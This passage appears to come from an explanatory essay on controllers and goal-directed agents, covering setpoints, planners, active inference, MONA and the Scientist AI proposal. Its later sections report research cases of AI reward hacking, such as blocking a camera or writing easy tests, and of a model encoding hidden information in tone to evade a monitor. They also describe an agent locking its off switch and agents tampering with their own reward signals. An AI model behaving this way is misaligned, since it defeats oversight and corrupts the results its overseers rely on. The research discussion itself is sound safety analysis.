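| 5–6 | Remove | Add |
| 7 | Remove | Nothing |
| 8–10 | Remove | Remove |

Only four of the eleven entries are wrong for the new setpoint, but the old table keeps the level at 4 cm forever, adding 9 to the sum of squared deviations at every step. To correct the table, the controller has to receive penalties based on the new setpoint and try actions that the table currently rules out.

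A designer could avoid the relearning by listing actions by deviation from the setpoint instead of by level, which amounts to adding a comparator. This works because the tank responds to the pump the same way at every level. Suppose the tank instead leaks a tenth of its water at each step, so that x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), with x measured from the bottom. Under the rule with k = 0.618, the level then settles at 86% of any setpoint, so a setpoint of 10 cm gives a level of 8.6 cm. Adding 0.1x* to the action removes the error, but the designer has to know the leakage rate. An integral term can find the right correction by feedback, but it needs time after each change.

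### Penalties and goals

A penalty function can express preferences that a single setpoint cannot. It can penalize a cold room more than an equally overheated one, or treat several different states as equally acceptable. But it is less useful for choosing an action. With a setpoint of 20 °C, a comparator produces +2 at 18 °C and −2 at 22 °C, so a fixed rule can turn the heater on in the first case and off in the second. A squared-error penalty is 4 in both cases, so the controller needs to predict which action will reduce it, or remember which action did so before.

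A controller that plans with a transition model can use a new penalty function immediately. A value function combines the penalties with the environment's dynamics, so a change in either usually means recalculating or relearning it.

When the goal is an input, the designer or the training process works out in advance how the controller should act for each goal. The rule u = −k(x − x*) is a simple goal-conditioned policy, with the setpoint x* as the goal. A neural network that has learned to follow many setpoints can switch between them without further learning, but it is not guaranteed to control well at a setpoint far outside its training. A policy does not have to encode how the environment works just because it takes a goal as input, unless the goals are as varied as those in the theorems on goal-conditioned agents.

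### Loops that set the goals of other loops

A driver chooses the reference speed of a cruise control, but no outside operator can directly set an animal's references. Perceptual control theory is an account of where those references come from. William Powers, Robert Clark and Robert McFarland set out the theory in a 1960 paper, reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989). They modelled behaviour as feedback loops arranged in levels. The lowest loops, which correspond largely to spinal reflexes, act on the muscles. A loop at the next level outputs "not a muscular force, but a goal", which is a reference signal for the loops below. If the higher loop added its own force to theirs, the lower loops would counteract it as a disturbance.

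The earlier rule for the cart, u = −0.25x − v, already has this structure. For a target position x*, we can write it as two loops:

reference velocity = 0.25 × (x* − x)
u = reference velocity − v

Suppose the cart starts at rest at 1 m and the target is at 0 m. The position loop sets a reference velocity of −0.25 m/s, and the velocity loop applies the force to reach it. After two seconds, the cart is at 0.75 m, the reference velocity has shrunk to −0.19 m/s, and the velocity loop has begun to brake. Moving the target changes only the position loop's reference.

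Neither loop simulates the cart, but the two have to be tuned to each other. With a gain of 0.25 in the position loop, the cart settles smoothly. With a gain of 1, it swings back and forth forever, because each new velocity takes a second to affect the position. Powers and his co-authors set this problem aside by assuming that the loops in their model were stable, because people normally are. They wrote that they would have given up if they had needed to design such a system.

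They proposed a separate system at the top of the hierarchy that compares the body's internal condition with genetically determined reference levels. When the two differ, the system reorganises connections in the brain at random, and it does so faster when the error is larger. Reorganisation slows as the error shrinks, so arrangements that reduce the error tend to last. This would let an animal acquire useful lower-level goals without a model of why they are useful, much as trial and error can find a good gain for the tank.

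They also suggested that higher loops set references by selecting from memory. A recording of a past sensory signal becomes the state to reproduce, like the speed stored by a cruise control's "set" button. In imagination, the recording would return directly to the higher loop, as if the lower loop had already reproduced it. They used this connection to explain how people can plan without acting. It would be a crude transition model, since it predicts that every lower loop reaches its reference. A controller could use it to check whether achieving certain sub-goals would satisfy a higher goal, but not whether those sub-goals were achievable.

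The theory's test for what someone is controlling is to disturb a variable and see whether the person counteracts the disturbance. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of a Mr Smith walking down a street. If he is walking for exercise, he should refuse a lift. If he is going to buy a newspaper, he should turn round on hearing that the shop has sold out and that a machine in the other direction still has some. The test can identify a controlled variable, but not how the controller represents its preferred value. The Watt governor, for example, counteracts changes in speed without a stored reference.

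### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, represents an agent's preferences as predictions. The agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how its observations arise, and tries to reduce the mismatch between the model's predictions and its actual observations. It can either revise its estimates or act to change what it observes. If the model predicts a warm room and the room is cold, the agent can reduce the mismatch by lighting the stove.

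Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derive ordinary PID control from this idea. They use a cruise control as their example. In a simplified version, let η be the target speed, y the measured speed and μ the controller's estimate. The mismatch to minimise is

a × (y − μ)² + b × (μ − η)²

The weights a and b are called precisions, and a higher precision means the model allows for less random variation. Suppose the target is 10 km/h and has a weight of 99, while the measured speed is 8 km/h and has a weight of 1. The best estimate is then 9.98 km/h. This is so close to the target that most of the remaining mismatch is between the estimate and the measurement, and only action can remove it.

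When the estimate equals the target, the action changes at the rate

π₁ × (η − y) − π₂ × y′ − π₃ × y″

where y′ is the car's acceleration and y″ is how fast the acceleration is changing. Adding up these changes over time gives a PID controller. The precisions π₁, π₂ and π₃ become its integral, proportional and derivative gains.

Under this interpretation, an engineer can tune the gains by adjusting the precisions to reduce the mismatch. Baltieri and Buckley tried this on 20 simulated cars, stopping the tuning before they applied a sudden disturbance. The tuning reduced the accumulated error after the disturbance but made the controllers more sensitive to sensor noise. Another precision determines how quickly the controller adopts a new target speed, without affecting how it responds to wind or hills. *Predictive Coding* (2021) adds that the derivation makes PID's hidden assumptions explicit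 and shows where an engineer could add knowledge of the dynamics.

The derivation doesn't show that an ordinary PID controller contains an accurate model of the car. It uses a linear model in which the speed rapidly returns to the target by itself, and an action changes the speed, the acceleration and the acceleration's rate of change by equal amounts. Neither is true of real cars. The "estimate" also fails the earlier test for a state estimate, because it stays near 10 km/h whether the car is doing 8 or 12. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) describes a similar case, in which an agent moves a block to a target even though its estimates of the block's position and velocity are very inaccurate. The agent's model includes an imaginary spring and damper that pull the block to the target.

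Baltieri and Buckley also cite a theorem that any optimality criterion can be recast as a prior belief. If so, we learn little about what is inside a controller from being able to describe its preference as a prediction.

Active inference agents that plan ahead do need a predictive model. Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, describe agents whose preferences are a probability distribution over future observations. One part of a plan's score is the average of −log(probability), taken over the observations that the plan is expected to produce. If the preferred temperatures form a bell curve centred on 20 °C with standard deviation σ, this comes to

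(temperature − 20)² / (2σ²) + a constant

This is the familiar squared penalty. The penalty for a deviation of 2 degrees is 2 when σ = 1 and 0.5 when σ = 2, so a narrower curve means a stronger preference. The rest of the score favours plans that would reduce the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

To calculate the score, the agent must predict what it would observe under each plan. In Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues' agent, a policy network chooses the actions, and the agent uses its generative model to improve that network. Changing the preferred distribution would therefore mean optimising the policy again, but the agent could reuse what its model had learned about the environment.

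### Do hunger and thirst have setpoints?

Biologists have long described the body as keeping temperature, blood sugar and other quantities near set points. *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, extends this picture to much of psychology. It describes the mind as a collection of "governors", each with a sensor, a set point, a comparator and an error signal. The governor for thirst senses the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood and has a set point of about 280–295 milliosmoles per kilogram. The series identifies thirst itself as the error signal because successful drinking brings thirst to zero but the concentration to 280–295.

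In Slime Mold Time Mold's account, some variables have two governors. For example, one keeps the body from getting too cold and another keeps it from getting too hot. Hunger and satiety also have separate set points, which are normally far enough apart not to conflict.

Steven Byrnes, in *Re SMTM*, agrees that the brain uses feedback control but thinks that describing it with a setpoint, a comparator and an error signal is too specific. His main example is the AgRP/NPY neurons, a well-studied group in the hypothalamus. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their outputs affect motivation to eat, pain tolerance, heat production and probably the conscious feeling of hunger. Asked whether this circuit has those three parts, he answers "kinda, but not really per se".

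Like the Watt governor, the circuit combines several influences, and its balance can depend on all of them. Byrnes's description doesn't require a neuron or a chemical to store a setpoint for body fat, although one could call a typical level the setpoint. Slime Mold Time Mold could reply that hunger is several drives, perhaps dozens, as the series suggests. This would explain why hunger has many inputs, but not why one group of neurons combines signals about the stomach, the gut and fat.

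Fever is better evidence for an adjustable setpoint. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes how a person at the start of a fever may shiver and reach for blankets while already warmer than normal. The body is defending a higher temperature. If it had merely lost its ability to cool itself, the person should feel hot. When the fever breaks, the person sweats until the temperature returns to normal. But this doesn't prove that a separate signal stands for the preferred temperature, because changing 220 to 240 in the governor's formula also makes it hold a higher speed.

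Weinberger also questions whether constancy is the right description. Body temperature and blood pressure vary with the body's needs, and regulation that anticipates those needs is called "allostasis". Such regulation is compatible with a setpoint that something else keeps adjusting, but a full explanation must also cover what adjusts the setpoint.

Byrnes's other objection is that people can act to prevent an error before it arises. He sometimes avoids drinking, for example, so that he won't need the toilet later. His bladder's error signal is zero at that moment, as the thermostat's was before the party, so a governor that responds only to its present error would not act.

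In Byrnes's account, governors trigger reflexes directly and also supply reward signals. A separate learning system uses those rewards, along with a model of the world and a value function, to choose voluntary actions. In the rival account, governors vote directly for actions, but Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that they may also predict. The pain governor, for example, may forecast pain, like a thermostat that turns on the furnace before a blizzard. The two accounts therefore disagree mainly about whether one shared system makes the predictions. Byrnes argues that it does, partly because people learn many things, such as spelling, that serve no particular governor.

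Slime Mold Time Mold objects to value functions, arguing that nothing has a fixed value. A heavy coat is worth wearing in Saskatchewan in January, but not in Arizona in summer. This is a good argument against giving each object a single value, but a value function scores states, not objects, and a state can include being cold. Byrnes makes a similar reply about doughnuts, which are rewarding to a hungry person but not to a full one.

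Neither side tests its account of voluntary action experimentally. The evidence about hunger neurons supports the narrower claim that a biological controller can have preferences without a single stored setpoint. It doesn't show that thirst or temperature regulation works the same way.

### Preferring something that no sensor measures

A comparator responds to a signal, which may not match the actual state of the world. Slime Mold Time Mold gives the example of an old thermostat whose metal coil has been tied so that it always reads 60 °F. If it is set to 72 °F, it keeps the furnace running however hot the house gets. Organisations can have the same problem. The discussion *without models* mentions a British National Health Service target for how long patients wait for a doctor's appointment. Doctors met the target by not letting patients book more than four weeks ahead, but patients still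 waited as long as before.

A setpoint for a sensor reading is enough if the preferred feature and the reading always change together. If they don't, the best reading may depend on something hidden. In the earlier example of a thermostat in a living room with a fireplace, suppose the owner wants the study to be 20 °C. The two rooms have the same temperature without a fire, but a fire makes the living room 6 degrees warmer than the study. The right setpoint for the living-room sensor is therefore 20 °C without a fire and 26 °C with one.

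If the controller knows only that there is a fire on a quarter of evenings, the setpoint s that minimises the expected squared deviation in the study is the one that minimises

0.75 × (s − 20)² + 0.25 × (s − 26)²

The best fixed setpoint is 21.5 °C, with an expected penalty of 6.75. A controller that could tell when the fire was lit could reduce this penalty to zero. It would change the sensor's setpoint according to its estimate of whether the fire was lit, while the owner's preference stayed the same.

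*Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, states the general idea that when a system can only infer a quantity, it controls that quantity by keeping the sensory inputs that reflect it at their expected level. In the fireplace example, this works only if the expected level changes when someone lights the fire. To adjust that level, the controller needs a state estimate and knowledge of how a fire affects the two rooms. It doesn't need to simulate sequences of actions, since it can still heat whenever the reading is below the adjusted setpoint.

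The controller can only compare its preference with the estimate, so it can't detect an error in the estimate from the deviation alone. If it wrongly infers that there is a fire, it will heat the study to 26 °C and calculate a deviation of zero.

For more abstract preferences, estimating the current state can be far more complicated than storing the preferred one. In Slime Mold Time Mold's account of fear, the brain estimates danger from evidence such as whether anything nearby looks or sounds like a tiger, then compares the estimate with an acceptable level. That level could be a single number, but estimating danger requires recognising tigers. The number's meaning also depends on how the brain estimates danger, so if experience changes the estimate, the brain can accept risks it used to reject even though the number is the same.

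## What follows for the design of goal-directed agents?

Agents with the same preferred state can learn, adapt and fail in very different ways, depending on what else they store. One might have only a fixed policy, another might choose actions using a learned value function, and a third might combine a transition model with a planner. The tank with whole-centimetre levels is simple enough to work through all three designs by hand.

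### Three designs for one tank

At each step, an agent adds or removes a litre, which changes the level by 1 cm, or does nothing. Each agent has learned to hold the level at 4 cm.

- The policy agent stores one action for each level.
- The value agent stores the total penalty to expect from each action at each level, and takes the action with the lowest total. After each step, it replaces the total for that action with the penalty it has just received plus the lowest total stored for the new level.
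- The planning agent stores the level that each action leads to, and uses a penalty function to compare plans.

The owner now raises the setpoint to 7 cm, and the penalties change to match.

| Agent | Steps until the level settles at 7 cm | Squared deviations up to then |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Never | 9 at every step |
| Value | 51 | 124 |
| Planning | 3 | 5 |

(When totals are equal, the value agent prefers adding water, then doing nothing.)

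The value agent first reaches 7 cm at step 33, but then removes water because its old totals are still better for lower levels. It has to try each misleading action until experience raises that action's total. The planning agent needs no new experience because the tank itself hasn't changed. With a comparator, the policy agent could also adapt immediately.

If someone wires the pump backwards, all three agents initially push the level the wrong way. The planning agent's first prediction is wrong by 2 cm. If its model represents the effect of a litre as a single number, that one error is enough to correct the number. The value agent learns only that an action turned out worse than expected, and the policy agent learns nothing.

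### What an error can teach

In the online argument about thermostats, the person who proposed the party example gave a general reason to expect models to learn faster. After a wrong prediction, the correct answer is available and shows how to change the model, whereas a reward shows only how well things went. For example, a thermostat that predicts the next camera image gets a correction for every pixel, and it can learn from recordings made while a different policy was in control. The person claimed that these advantages make a model helpful, but not that a controller must have one.

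Tu and Recht's results support this for linear systems, where fitting a model needed far less data than policy gradient. Language-model agents trained by reward also use data inefficiently. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) examines a small model trained on household tasks with a reward for the outcome of the whole attempt. Between 39% and 47% of attempts were partly successful but earned zero reward, the same as complete failures. The success rate was 76.7% on short tasks and 53.5% on long ones. The paper's method, which uses milestones within each task, raised the share of attempts that contributed to learning from 23.7% to 82.0%. So some of the waste comes from the reward's timing, and a designer can reduce it without giving the agent a model of its environment.

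The sceptic in the thermostat argument raised a difficulty with learning a model while controlling. Suppose the original tank always runs with u = −0.618x, and a program tries to fit

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t)

to the records. The true values are a = 1 and b = 1, but a = 0.691 and b = 0.5 fit equally well, because both imply that the next deviation is 0.382 times the present one. More data of the same kind would not help. The reply was that the controller should occasionally do something else to test its model. Even one unusual action would separate the two candidates here, at the cost of slightly worse control for a while.

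### Planners that exploit their own errors

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick plans whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the best estimate will look better than it is by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is 3.2. A value agent that compares three actions has the same problem, but its average overestimate at each choice is only 0.85.

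*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026) describes this failure in agents that plan with learned models. The planner can exploit errors in the predicted dynamics, the predicted rewards or the value function, which estimates the rewards after the plan ends. Evers counters this by averaging estimates from several dynamics models and several planning depths. In the example of 100 plans, averaging four models with independent errors would halve the overestimate to 1.25. Models trained on the same data may share errors, so the real improvement could be smaller.

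When the planner recalculated the training targets for stored experience, Evers also made it pessimistic about plans on which the models disagreed. Moderate pessimism helped a simulated humanoid walk, but strong pessimism made a simulated dog run worse. The complete method learned more efficiently than earlier ones on two sets of difficult control tasks and matched the best of them on an easier set. So planners' tendency to exploit model errors is a weakness, but it doesn't eliminate their advantage in data efficiency.

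Planners can also be easier to inspect. An engineer can compare the water level that the tank's planning agent predicts after each action with the actual level, and can read the agent's penalties separately. The value agent's totals mix facts about the pump with the owner's preferences, and the policy agent stores only actions. But a separate model isn't necessarily readable. Evers's agents predict future states in an abstract code that the network learned, not in positions and speeds.

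### Short horizons as a safety measure

A planner that looks far ahead can find strategies its designers never considered, so one proposal is to shorten the horizon of the agent's objective. But myopic controllers can fail badly, as one did in the wrong-way system.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the future, and the agent receives this judgement as an immediate reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximises

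reward now + expected future rewards

whereas under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it maximises

reward now + approval now

The aim is to prevent reward hacking over several steps, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

In one test, an agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point. Each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can score twice if it first pushes another box in front of the camera. An agent that adds up future rewards therefore has a reason to block the camera. A myopic agent immediately loses 0.01 by blocking it and gets no approval for doing so.

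Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models on two tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy, followed by bad programs that passed them. In the other, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the rewritten version. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the ordinarily trained model hid the information in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Models trained with the same rewards but a myopic objective did neither. Their measured rewards were lower, but their programs did better on good tests that they hadn't written.

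Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer in a single step. MONA also fails if the approval depends on what actually happens. When the researchers based their approval of each rewritten loan application on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it, the model again learned to use the application's tone to influence the copy.

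In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test what happens when approval is less reliable. The first two rows below use data released with the original experiment. In the last row, a program had to learn which actions to approve.

| Training | Hacks the reward | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

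The last row comes from a pilot run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent rarely completed the task, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

MONA can also exclude good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

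*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) finds that agents trained on short runs of computer work give up too early, partly because such runs seldom show how to recover from mistakes or check results. Agents trained on very long runs carried on unnecessarily. These findings concern the length of the training examples, not the horizon of the objective, but a designer who shortens both may lose useful persistence along with unwanted planning.

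### Planning inside a system with a myopic objective

A system trained on a myopic objective may still plan. One participant in an online discussion pointed out that a language model trained to predict only the next word probably still thinks ahead, because a good guess about the rest of a sentence helps it predict the next word.

Another participant proposed an experiment to distinguish this from pursuing future rewards. The training text would contain long runs of a meaningless word at random places. A model that optimized for later accuracy might predict the word too often, risking an error now for the chance to start a run that is easy to predict. The proposer expected a language model not to do this, because nothing in its training lets future success affect the present prediction. The first participant replied that the data could teach a model to take the future into account, since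 people plan when they write, and suggested training a model to predict the moves of a chess program that searches ahead.

The chess network Leela learned to imitate a tree search. Its look-ahead shows that a system can learn to plan from an objective that covers one move at a time, but not that the system would sacrifice present accuracy for future accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar distinction about MONA, a training method that removes the incentive for reward hacking over several steps. MONA isn't guaranteed to remove a tendency to hack that the model acquired in some other way, such as from earlier training.

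### Does a setpoint make an agent modest?

A regulator that holds the water in its tank at a setpoint of 4 cm can have a reason to acquire resources or resist interference, because doing so can help it keep control of the level. An agent that maximises the amount of water has a further reason, since it can always gain from another litre.

Suppose a hose adds 1 cm to the tank at every step and the regulator's pump removes it. If the pump stops, the level rises until the tank overflows at 10 cm above the setpoint. There is a 1% chance that someone will switch the pump off for good before the next step. The regulator can prevent this by locking the switch, but doing so puts the level 3 cm from the setpoint for one step, which adds 9 to the total squared deviation.

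| Horizon (steps) | Expected penalty if the switch is unlocked | Penalty for locking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 9 |
| 16 | 9.85 | 9 |
| 100 | 93.85 | 9 |

With a horizon of 16 steps or more, the regulator does better by locking the switch. It needs only a preference about the water and a way to affect whether it can keep pumping, not a preference for power or survival. For the same reason, it can gain by protecting its sensor or securing a spare battery. If its objective concerns the sensor's reading and not the water itself, the regulator can also gain by fixing the reading at the setpoint.

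*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever an agent's initial goal. It also cites a 2022 result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that the best strategy for maximising reward, if feasible, is for the agent to preserve itself and take control of the reward.

For the tank, the argument holds only if the regulator has an action that locks the switch and has learned that locking it keeps the pump running. The plain multiplier meets neither condition. The objective must also count deviations after the pump stops. Otherwise, being switched off spares the regulator all later penalties, so it could even gain by switching itself off.

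The case for homeostatic designs, which try to keep several needs near preferred levels, is that bounded goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions. The tank example partly supports this. Suppose the first lock reduces the risk from 1% to 0.01%. With a horizon of 100 steps, a second lock would reduce the expected penalty by at most 0.94 and cost another 9, so the regulator should stop at one. But with a horizon of 10,000 steps, the remaining risk has an expected penalty of 99.9, and a second lock is worthwhile. The setpoint limits how much water is worth having, but the amount of security worth having still depends on the horizon and the cost of security.

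A designer could also tell the agent to accept any plan with an expected penalty below 10. With a horizon of 10 steps, both leaving the switch alone (3.85) and locking it (9) would be acceptable, so the rule removes the need to lock the switch but doesn't forbid it.

### A test of bounded rewards

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a bounded reward protects an agent from tampering with its own signals. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They had three needs (seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors), each of which started at 0.5 in every attempt and grew over time. An agent's drive was the sum of its squared needs, and its reward at each step was the reduction in that drive. The drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 in total from relieving its needs, however often it did so.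 Reaching the goal earned up to 1 more.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. The table shows how many training runs, each with a different random seed, produced an agent that reliably solved the task.

| Task | Without the reset action | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Key, locked door and ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Metoyer attributes the agents' failure to the learning algorithm, not to a reward that made abandoning the task for tampering the best policy. In each of 200 layouts of the first task, an agent could score at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and solving the task. The trained agents scored only about 0.7 and chose their actions almost at random.

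The agent succeeded in 3 of 20 runs when the penalty for each reset was 0.01, and in all 20 when it was 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that the higher penalty would not be enough. In the same setting, agents with no needs succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, so needs that the agent could reset without penalty were worse than none. Needs without a reset action, however, had led to success in all 20.

The bound limited how much the agents could gain by tampering, but not how much tampering could interfere with learning. The evidence comes from one algorithm in small grid worlds and covers only tampering with an internal signal. It doesn't show whether a regulator would secure its power supply, because these agents had no off switch to guard.

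### Extracting an agent's model for oversight

An overseer might be able to recover what an agent knows about its environment even if the agent is otherwise hard to inspect, and Richens and colleagues propose using their extraction procedure for this. Several safety methods need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, and the researchers worry that agents will become capable in environments that people can't model.

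Scale limits how useful the procedure is to an overseer. In an environment with 2,000 transition probabilities, it may have to query the agent on about 250 goals for each probability at a goal depth of 501, or 500,000 in all. Richens and colleagues leave faster methods to future work. Another limit is that the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for rare events.

The procedure also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. An agent that chose its answers to mislead the overseer would violate this assumption, and the theorem provides no way to detect the violation.

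To predict what an agent will do, an overseer needs to know the agent's beliefs, including the false ones. The procedure can recover these beliefs if the agent plans well with them, but it doesn't reveal what the agent will prefer when nobody gives it a goal. An extracted model could show that a plan would disable an off switch, but not whether the agent would choose that plan.

### Predictors without agents

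Another approach is to build the predictive model and leave out the agent. Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, in which one component generates explanations of the data and another estimates the probability of an answer to a question. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Their system would have no goals, and it could affect the world only through its probability estimates. Its training data would record that someone wrote a claim, without treating the claim as true, so that the system would explain human goals instead of imitating them.

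Even honest predictions can influence events. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If the system predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

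*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that a disinterested predictor, one whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, is unlikely to develop hidden goals. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such predictors are very rare among all possible ones and that nothing in training favours them. It then proves that, under these and other assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

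The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. The argument for rarity rests on plausibility, and nobody has yet measured rarity in a full system. The paper specifies what converting ordinary text into labelled claims must achieve, but doesn't provide a complete method. Its test for harm relies on what an ideal reasoner could infer from the data, so it offers no protection against hazards the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit behind the work, adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

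Those larger agents may be easy to build. A program that accurately predicts the tank's level becomes a controller if someone adds a loop that tries each action in the predictor and carries out the best one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that the people behind the project have not thought through what would follow if it succeeded, and that Scientist AI would run into the same kind of alignment failures as agents.

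Richens and colleagues prove that agents with many goals contain models, but their theorems don't rule out a predictive model without goals. One commenter in an online discussion has conjectured something close to the converse, that the simplest simulator of a planner must itself contain a planner. If that is true, a system that predicts people well would contain planning machinery. The conjecture doesn't settle whether the system would use that machinery for goals of its own.

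Bengio and colleagues also propose using the predictor as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action if the probability of harm is too high. This could bring back the problem of planners that exploit errors. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000. If an agent can try 10,000 different harmful actions, and the errors are independent, at least one gets through 63% of the time. The 2025 proposal includes a partial remedy similar to Evers's pessimism. The guardrail would estimate how uncertain its predictions are and apply a stricter limit when they are less reliable.
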